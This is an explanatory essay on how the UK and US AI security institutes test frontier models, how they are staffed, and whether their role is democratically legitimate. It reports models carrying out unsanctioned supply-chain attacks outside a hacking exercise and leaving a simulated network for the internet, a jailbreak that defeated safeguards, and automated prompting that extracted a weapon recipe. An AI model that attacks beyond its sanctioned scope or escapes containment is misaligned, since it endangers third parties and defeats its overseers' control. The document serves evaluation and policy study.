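This flexibility has practical advantages. CAISI announced its new agreements within weeks of Mythos, whereas a body whose duties Congress had fixed in 2023 might have had to wait for new legislation before taking on classified testing or Chinese models. The loose legal basis may even have saved the institute in January 2025. If Biden had established it in the order itself, as he did the White House AI Council, Trump's revocation would have removed its legal basis as well as its instructions.

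The drawback is that outsiders may not learn of a change until long afterwards. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the administration had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Some critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more money and attention. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the public had no published order or mandate by which to judge either view.

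Congress controls CAISI's budget, which gives it some influence over how much of its job the agency can do. Some members also want to make the agency permanent. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that it had kept "many of the same functions" under both presidents, but that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, MeriTalk reported. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, agreed at the same hearing that Congress should make it permanent, though he wanted it to concentrate on standards. In June 2026, a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

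## What happens when an institute tests a model?

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The institute and the company first have to agree on what the tests will cover, which safeguards the company will switch off, and whether the model may use the internet. An institute doesn't need an agreement to test a model with published weights, such as the DeepSeek models that CAISI has evaluated.

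### Choosing a model and getting access

AISI could not test every new model in 2024, so it chose those most likely to have dangerous abilities. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), staff estimated that likelihood from the computing power used to train a model and how easily people could use it.

Basic access means sending prompts to the model through the developer's interface and reading the answers. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), AISI usually had only this access in its first months and could not examine the training data. Without that data, testers find it harder to tell which dangerous subjects a model may have learned about.

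By 2025 OpenAI was giving AISI much more. That May, AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in two products, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not made public;
- versions of the models without some of their safeguards;
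- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for OpenAI;
- test conditions in which OpenAI switched off selected protections, including its system for banning accounts.

Real attackers have none of these advantages, which OpenAI says helped AISI find some faults that an outsider would have struggled to discover. That is useful for repairing safeguards, but it makes it harder to tell how likely a real attack was to succeed.

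### Designing the test

AISI concentrates on the risks that could do the most harm and those where government has special expertise, such as national security. Staff work out how a model might contribute to the harm. For an attack on a power grid, for instance, they ask which skills the attacker would need and test the model for those. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so staff use harmless substitute tasks. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* stresses that staff must then check with specialists that the substitute is a fair guide to the real task.

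The quickest tests are sets of questions. Specialists write a marking guide, a second AI model grades the answers, and staff compare its marks with those of human experts. AISI found that language models' accuracy on one set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In other tests, the model gets tools and a longer task, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a practice computer system. AISI also asks experts to probe models by hand and runs studies that compare people using a model with people using only existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring what a model adds to the danger, but they are too slow to run for every risk.

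In its early work on bias, a subject it has since dropped, AISI used a simple test to isolate what caused a model's career advice to change. Staff invented profiles of teenagers and asked the model to recommend careers, changing details such as the parents' occupations. The model recommended that a teenager interested in French and history become a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when they were less affluent.

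Developers' schedules leave little time for thorough testing. AISI planned to start with automated tests, which would take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Worrying results would lead to another week or two of testing by hand, and the most serious cases to several weeks of expert testing. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI released the model 22 days later, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). AISI ran its hardest hacking test on the same model between 10 and 13 November, in the last week before release.

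### The Zero Energy test

AISI published the results of that hacking test on 1 December 2026. It ran the test on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anybody. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked on it for five months with the American security company SpecterOps. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped to review the design.

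AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, imitated a small, poorly defended network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range had stronger defences and no planted route.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. It gave them access to the network but no login details, and told them only to take administrative control of the computers in the company's research division. The models had to work out how to do this themselves. The table combines figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

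| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (released in July 2026) | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but as Thesis9 points out, that compares passing a test with building one. The comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would have needed.

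The models succeeded sooner than AISI's staff had expected. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, in a post that Constantin reproduces. The models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI ran them without the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated defences, but no security team monitored it or responded to the attack. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because they worked poorly in the simulation, and that the computers lacked the latest security updates.

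AISI also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. In effect, the models started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold inside the company. This makes the result weaker evidence that the models can break in from outside, but matters less for what they did once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

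### What a test can prove

AISI concluded from Zero Energy that the two Astra models could compromise a well-defended network without human help, using routes that nobody had planted for them. The test does not show whether a security team would have noticed them, or whether they would have done lasting damage to a working company. Most companies also have larger networks, with cloud services and real users, which give an attacker more ways in but also more to search.

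AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. A customer who asked the released version to attack a company would first have to get past these safeguards, though they can fail. When AISI tested the safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

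The results could also understate what the models can do. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling" because a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide might produce a stronger attack. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, but OpenAI had also found in its own tests that the model could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target.

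Results depend heavily on the choice of target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that the model could be a meaningful danger to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI's later result seems to contradict this, unless Irregular's best-defended targets were harder to attack than Zero Energy. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they were, because there is no common scale for how well defended a network is.

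A test of hacking ability also cannot show that a particular use of a model is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that safety depends on how people use a product and on its surroundings, so a test of the underlying model reveals little about the safety of an application built on it. The test result does not even settle whether using the model to hack is harmful, since a company could use the same ability to find holes in its own network. OpenAI offers approved security users a less restricted version for such work.

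### What an institute can do with a bad result

An institute that finds something alarming can tell the developer, inform ministers and other agencies, or publish its findings. In 2025 AISI met OpenAI's staff about once a week and reported faults as it found them. Ministers may hear of a danger before the public does. For example, AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the pace of AI development two days before AISI published the Zero Energy report. When the report came out, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess how well they could withstand attacks.

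In 2024 AISI said that it would publish only a selection of its results, leaving out commercial secrets and matters of national security, and would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. The Zero Energy report is more open than that policy suggests. Its technical account lists the test's weaknesses.

Institutes often publish their findings after a model is released. AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model went on sale. Some results appear first in a system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes AISI's evaluations of how the model behaves and how well people can monitor its reasoning.

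AISI published another test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, though it had run the test before the model's release. Staff gave the model a hacking exercise in a fully simulated world to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, in which the model put malicious code into simulated open-source projects that other software depends on. Constantin (2026) reported supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations.

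AISI cannot by itself stop a release or order a change to a model, and it does not set the threshold for action. AISI said that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the company's own risk framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI also decides what to do when a model reaches that level, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra four days after AISI's test ended.

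### Do developers change their models after a test?

Developers have changed their safeguards after tests by both institutes. In 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by repairing some products, improving its policy enforcement and retraining some of the filters that look for dangerous content. AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger afterwards. CAISI, which has also tested Anthropic's safeguards, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer running a user's session. CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

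This is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, and the company chose which examples to publish. But SecureBio, a tester outside government, describes a similar sequence. It found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, running without its external filters, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request in the test. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

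Zero Energy's effect is less clear. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on risky hacking requests than the version AISI had tested, and with extra vetting for customers who wanted fewer restrictions. But OpenAI had also rated the model Critical itself, so it may have planned those measures anyway. In all these cases the developer adjusted its safeguards or products, but no account describes a developer delaying a release because of an institute's findings.

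### Testing that depends on goodwill

Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let AISI test their latest models before release, though no law required them to. By May 2024, according to press reports cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it had asked for.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that this kind of testing suits companies better than the public. A developer can give AISI one version of a model and sell another, and even small changes may affect how safeguards work. SecureBio's experience shows how quickly a version can change, although in that case the change was an improvement. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared the arrangement to testing a medicine by standards its manufacturer had written, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It concluded that testing "is only meaningful"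 when the law lets officials block a release.

That conclusion goes too far, because voluntary tests have led to repairs that made products safer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's Andrew Strait was more moderate in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, calling evaluations "worth investing in" if legislation and enforcement supported them. The criticism is strongest where a company and an institute disagree. OpenAI had its own reasons to fix a flaw that let attackers take over its customers' sessions. Acting on a finding that called for a long and expensive delay would take much more goodwill.

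Companies can also have good reasons to limit access. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking test with internet access, so that the models could find tools as a real attacker would. Models from OpenAI and another developer went outside the simulated network, and AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had told the models which systems were off limits, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. It noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

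OpenAI (2026) responded by reviewing how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and reduced safeguards. AISI ran Zero Energy that November with the internet switched off, but OpenAI's models still lacked their safeguards against hacking.

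## Who works at the institutes, and why are experts given the job?

AISI's staff spent months building the Zero Energy network, then had to judge how much a fault in it had helped the models. Few career civil servants could do either job, so both governments recruit outside the civil service, from the small group of people who have built, attacked or studied advanced AI models.

### Where the staff and leaders come from

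The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its technical staff come from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) adds the British intelligence agencies. Several senior scientists had worked for the developers whose models AISI tests. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming AISI's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who led its research earlier in 2026, had between them run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, studied at Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

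The directors' careers have been closer to government. Oliver Ilott, the first director, became interim director general for AI in the science department in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports his move to lead the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ and has returned there. Henry de Zoete, who took over in August 2026, had advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He had also founded a start-up.

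The government chooses these leaders without a vote in Parliament. In August 2025 Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser while staying at AISI. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she would answer directly to Keir Starmer and the technology secretary, so she could take AISI's findings straight to them. It also meant that the same person helped produce the evidence and advised on how to respond to it.

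In the United States, the Commerce Department appoints CAISI's director, who does not need the Senate's approval. The director of NIST does need it.

### Hiring outside the normal rules

British departments normally have to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) promises this in adverts such as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. In 2024 AISI also asked for a faster route. The specialists it wanted usually go from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

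The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. AISI's department argued that the team had to start quickly and that it could not find the skills elsewhere in government. The Commission agreed to try "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for certain types of role without open competition if they passed technical and behavioural interviews. After monitoring the results, the Commission raised the department's allowance and extended the scheme to other organisations.

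The AI Security Institute (AISI) says candidates for technical posts still submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and go through two to four interviews, including one with its leaders. Outsiders can't easily check the exemptions. The Commission publishes those it approves at Pay Band 2, the grade of a director, and above. Most researchers rank lower, so the public list doesn't show how many of them AISI hired through exemptions.

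AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some roles need no security vetting. For the rest, the usual clearances require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Some tests depend on classified information, which a researcher who has just moved to Britain may have to wait years to see.

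### Pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its specialists far more than the ordinary civil service scale allows. Its 2026 advert *Cyber Security Researcher* offered between £85,000 and £135,000, depending on seniority. A 2025 advert on the recruitment site Jobijoba offered up to £145,000, of which £68,770 was base salary. The rest was a "technical talent allowance", which lets AISI roughly double a specialist's pay without raising their grade.

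The American figure is almost identical. IFP puts the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington at $195,200, or about £145,000, and says that NIST would have to use special pay authorities to offer senior researchers more. Companies pay far more. The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars for what some called a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave.

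### The argument from expertise

IFP begins its case for expert staff by arguing that AI companies keep much of what they know about their models secret because they compete with each other. What does get out tends to circulate among specialists. Policymakers receive few briefings, and most of those are general and sanitised. This leaves important questions unanswered, such as whether AI systems already running in secure government facilities have flaws that an attacker could exploit.

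Finding a model's weaknesses takes skill as well as access. The New York Times described a session in which four AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, and an official who stopped there would have concluded that the safeguard worked. The experts then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

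Results can be just as hard to interpret. A minister who saw only a model's score would not know whether it had solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. IFP notes that testers may have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to find out.

The best practical evidence for the argument comes from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. A ministry without expert staff would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account.

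Hiring experts reduces the institutes' knowledge gap with industry but does not close it. The New York Times reported that researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) receive no information about how companies train their leading models, whereas the institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details.

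Some supporters would give experts a larger role. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists expressed hope to the Associated Press that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would "enact policy". IFP's argument doesn't justify that role, because knowing how much a model helps with an attack is different from deciding how much danger to accept in return for its benefits.

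### A small pool of candidates

Experts are valuable because few people know how to test a frontier model, but this also leaves the institutes with few candidates to choose from. Someone with that skill has probably worked for a company that makes these models, or hopes to. A tester who may soon apply for a job at OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

AISI's record gives little sign that the prospect of industry jobs has softened its work. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times, and a company may well want to hire the person who found them. Not all of its leaders leave for industry. Ilott stayed in the civil service, Beaumont returned to intelligence work, and Leung combined the post of vice-chair with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, the Cabinet Office announced. Junior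 researchers have more to gain from moving to industry, and much less is public about where they go.

Candidates may also hold similar beliefs, since people who choose careers testing AI for catastrophic dangers tend to take those dangers seriously. Paul Winfree, a former official in Donald Trump's first administration, made this complaint about the US institute in *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, published in National Review. He also objected that the institute had attracted cultural anthropologists and other academics with little experience of technology. The two complaints are in tension, because hiring people from outside the field is one way to avoid a staff who all think alike.

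### Rules on conflicts of interest

American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in an official matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child, unless an exemption or waiver applies. Under ethics regulations, employees should also generally stand aside from specific matters involving a company they left within the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, although the agency can authorise an exception. Officials may later join a company they tested, but they may never lobby the government on its behalf about the specific matters they handled.

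AISI's staff work under the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Civil servants must declare relevant interests to their department, and for up to two years after leaving they may need permission to take some outside jobs.

A small institute can lose expertise it needs when staff recuse themselves over conflicts of interest. A tester who has just arrived from OpenAI should not test OpenAI's models, but probably understands them better than anyone else at the institute.

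Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold the stake after joining the government to deal with the conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that its value could soon reach $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive" but right. The newspaper doesn't give the date of the sale or the size of the stake.

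The most awkward American case involved Elon Musk, who was not on the institute's staff. In early 2025 he was leading the Trump administration's drive to cut federal jobs, known as DOGE, while his company xAI had an agreement to work with the institute. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that most of the institute's employees were on probation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that this status applies to people who are new to the civil service or have recently changed jobs within it, and makes them much easier to dismiss. Musk therefore had influence over whether people who might test his company kept their jobs. They did keep them, which Axios attributed to objections from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skill.

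Outsiders have little information to check for other conflicts of interest. AISI describes its staff's previous employers in general terms, without a breakdown. In the United States, anyone may request the financial disclosures of senior officials, but those of more junior employees are confidential. The public can't readily find out how many testers own shares in an AI company, or how often they have stood aside from a test.

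### The appointment of Paul Christiano

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign because they expected Paul Christiano to get a leading post at the new US institute. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge, and wrote that the choice had reportedly come straight from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

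Staff thought the hiring was rushed and lacked transparency, according to Global Village Space's *NIST Employees Express Opposition to Potential Appointment of ‘Effective Altruist’ AI Researcher*. They also feared for the institute's objectivity because of Christiano's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions today.

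Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment in April. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him as head of AI safety, along with a chief vision officer, an acting chief operating officer, a senior adviser and a head of international engagement. The acting chief operating officer, Mara Campbell, was a Commerce Department official who had worked on the response to Covid-19. The government said nothing about the reported threats. Ars Technica reported that the Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing, and that it had found no public announcement from any NIST employee considering leaving.

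The evidence for a revolt is therefore weak, but the worry about objectivity was reasonable at an agency whose measurements are useful only if rival companies trust them. Christiano had publicly estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, which Winfree later quoted as an example of "apocalyptic thinking". This belief does not make a measurement wrong, and someone who expects a danger may look harder for it. The belief could have more influence on choices that measurement can't settle, such as which danger to test for first or how to describe an ambiguous result.

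The episode suggests that career scientists had little say over who led the institute. The post was officially non-political, yet a member of the President's cabinet made the appointment. The objectors had no Senate vote or public hearing in which to make their case, and they reportedly threatened to resign instead.

### The removal of Collin Burns

Two years later, the White House seems to have overruled the Commerce Department on an appointment. The department had hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as CAISI's director. He started on Monday 20 April 2026, and by Thursday the White House had pushed him out, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute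 with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, reports that Burns left after the White House realised where he had worked.

A Commerce Department official gave a blander account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In this version, the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

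The accounts differ on who made the decision. The Post's sources, though anonymous, gave a reason for it, and the department's explanation hardly counts as one. If officials had simply doubted Burns's impartiality, they could have asked him to recuse himself from work on Anthropic's models for a time, although that would have seriously handicapped a new director in the month of Mythos. But the reported objection was to Anthropic in particular, which had quarrelled with the President, and it would not have applied to a candidate from a company on better terms with the White House. Anthropic's researchers now have good reason to hesitate before applying to CAISI, which can't easily do without them.

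The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall was in charge when CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May, and resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had called Fall "the next Director". Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason for his departure and that Trump's spokesperson declined to comment.

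Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He had just become head of NIST (NIST, 2026), a job for which the Senate had confirmed him. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director of the centre within weeks, but it had not done so by early November.

The White House has moved closer to running the centre directly. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Nobody has published the three officials' names. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick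 had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, at about the time Burns lost his job.

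## Is it undemocratic to give this work to unelected experts?

Nobody elected the people who test AI models for governments, and in Britain and the United States no legislature passed an act to create the bodies they work for. Some critics conclude that the arrangement is undemocratic. Their objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who take decisions that bind the public must have authority from an elected body and must answer to one.
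2. The institutes' staff have no such authority and do not answer to an elected body.
3. The staff take decisions that bind the public.
4. Their role is therefore illegitimate.

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf explains why binding decisions need special justification. A government can make rules for everybody, pay for them with public resources and, in the last resort, enforce them by coercion. People are supposed to obey those rules even when they disagree with them. Scharpf finds two grounds for this duty in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people". Citizens may owe obedience because the decisions express what they want (input legitimacy) or because the decisions serve their common interest (output legitimacy).

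An institute needs more than competence to answer the objection. Scharpf's idea of government for the people also includes protections against abuse, such as individual rights, independent courts and officials who answer, directly or indirectly, to voters. But it does not require every decision-maker to stand for election. Unelected judges and central bankers make decisions that bind the public, using powers that elected bodies gave them.

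### Do the staff take binding decisions?

The experts at these institutes mostly have no power to make binding decisions. AISI cannot veto releases, and CAISI's position is similar. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. When the US government suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026, CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on what happened.

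Nobody is obliged to act on a test result, but advice can still shape decisions, because a minister who hears that a model is dangerous will find that hard to ignore. A developer may also tighten its filters after a test, and a customer whose harmless request is then blocked had no say in the change. In that case, though, the company made the decision, and the customer can complain to it or go to a competitor.

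However, the institutes spend public money. Under Scharpf's definition, that counts as exercising governing authority, so an elected body must approve it even if the staff only give advice.

### Who gave the staff their authority?

In Britain, AISI's directors answer to a minister, who answers to Parliament, and Parliament votes on the government's spending. In the United States, CAISI's staff work for a department whose head the President chooses and the Senate confirms. Staff at both institutes therefore answer indirectly to elected politicians. Critics have a stronger case when they question the institutes' authority, because neither legislature voted to create its institute or to change its tasks.

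Paul Winfree made the fullest American version of this complaint in National Review in October 2024. Winfree runs the Economic Policy Innovation Center, a think tank, and had directed budget policy in Donald Trump's first White House. He called the US institute an "unlawful agency" that Congress had neither created nor funded. He accused the Biden administration of paying for it with money meant for other purposes and staffing it with alarmists such as Paul Christiano. Technology companies had just asked Congress to write the institute into law, which Winfree took as a sign that they meant to control it.

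Winfree was right that no act of Congress had created the institute. The House Science Committee (2026) also describes it as a creation of the Biden administration. But a department can set up an office under powers it already has, and Congress had required NIST, under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. Testing frontier models goes further than writing a framework, but it is a natural job for a measurement agency. Winfree did not identify a law that the Commerce Department had broken, so "unauthorised" would have been fairer than "unlawful".

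### Where did the money come from?

In March 2024 Congress passed a package of six spending bills that included $10 million in initial funding to establish the institute, according to Ripon Advance, a news site that follows Republican politicians. Two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, welcomed the money. Winfree was therefore wrong when he wrote, seven months later, that Congress had "never appropriated any funding" for the institute.

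Spending acts often give an agency a large sum and leave the detailed breakdown to an accompanying statement. Here, that statement is the *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024), published in the Congressional Record. Section 4 of the act (U.S. Congress, 2024) gives it the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement written by negotiators from both chambers.

American budgeting distinguishes between authorising a programme and appropriating money for it, so a year's funding is not the same as a law setting out what an institute may do. This distinction supports Winfree's complaint that Congress had not authorised the institute, but it does not make the claim about funding correct.

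Winfree's next figure was accurate. MeriTalk reported that the institute received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help agencies update their technology. In GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), the fund's managers explained that they made the award because agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, and a central testing service could save the government billions of dollars.

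Winfree objected that Congress had meant the fund for specific upgrades, not for an institute's general running costs. The objection has some force, because the fund's managers said the award would "support the growth" of the institute, which sounds like more than an upgrade. But they announced the award publicly and made it from a fund that Congress had set up. CAISI also received part of its 2026 budget from a government technology loan, so the practice was not limited to Biden's administration.

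One accusation was that the administration had repurposed $337 million from BEAD, a programme to bring fast internet to rural homes, and that the institute appeared to be benefiting. That sum would have been more than thirty times the $10 million Congress had provided.

The figure may come from a misunderstanding. NTIA (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs the broadband programme, uses NIST's help to manage its infrastructure grants. NIST's *2024 George A. Uriano Award* (2024) honoured staff who had cut BEAD grant processing time to 26 business days. Money passing to NIST for that work could have looked like AI funding. This is only a guess, but without better evidence the accusation should carry no weight.

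Winfree urged Congress to reject any attempt to make the institute permanent by law, even though an act of Congress would have answered the main complaint, that Congress had not authorised the institute. Winfree opposed such a law because the industry was asking for it, so the case depends heavily on the charge that companies would control the institute.

### When may elected politicians delegate?

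In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), the political theorist Giandomenico Majone examines why elected politicians hand power to officials whom voters cannot remove. The oldest explanation is that officials know more. Majone finds this inadequate because politicians can hire experts as advisers, and legislators manage to write very detailed tax laws. Delegation also saves legislators time and lets them avoid blame, but Majone thinks its main purpose today is to make politicians' promises credible.

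Majone's example is a company deciding whether to build a power station. Once the station is built, the company cannot move it, and politicians may be tempted to please voters by forcing prices below cost. A company that expects this will not build. If an independent regulator sets prices, the company has more reason to believe that the government will keep its promise.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, agrees that credibility is the best reason to delegate but sees a danger in relying on it alone. Almost every part of government has trouble keeping promises, so the argument could justify handing nearly everything to officials. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, would therefore give power to an independent agency only under these conditions:

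- the public broadly agrees on the agency's purpose;
- politicians would struggle to stick to that purpose themselves;
- the agency does not have to make major choices about basic values or about who gains and who loses.

Tucker also sets conditions for how the agency should work. After public debate, legislators should give it a clear objective and be able to check whether the agency is meeting that objective. A committee should make the agency's decisions by vote, and those decisions should restrict freedom no more than the objective requires. The agency should publish the principles it will follow and enough information for legislators to decide whether to keep, change or abolish the arrangement. Legislators should also decide in advance what happens in an emergency that goes beyond the agency's powers.

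Majone adds that officials should give reasons for their decisions, and that elected politicians should be able to overrule them openly. In Germany, if the competition authority blocks a merger, the companies can appeal to the economics minister, who must obtain an opinion from a separate expert commission before deciding. The minister can still approve the merger, but the public can see that the minister has overruled the experts. Majone notes that ministers rarely do this.

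### An institute that only advises

Tucker argued in The Regulatory Review (*Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*) that the need for expertise does not by itself justify an independent agency, because experts could publish advice and leave the decisions to politicians. Ministers gave AISI roughly this advisory role, and CAISI has a similar one. Neither is an independent agency in Tucker's sense, because their leaders have no special job security, their budgets depend on yearly political decisions, and they control no policy of their own.

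Several of the conditions matter less for an advisory body. The public need not agree on its purpose in advance, because a minister can change that purpose, as Peter Kyle did when AISI stopped focusing on bias. Politicians have not bound themselves to a policy, so there is no promise to make credible. There is also little need for a voting committee or a limit on interference with freedom, because nobody has to obey the institute.

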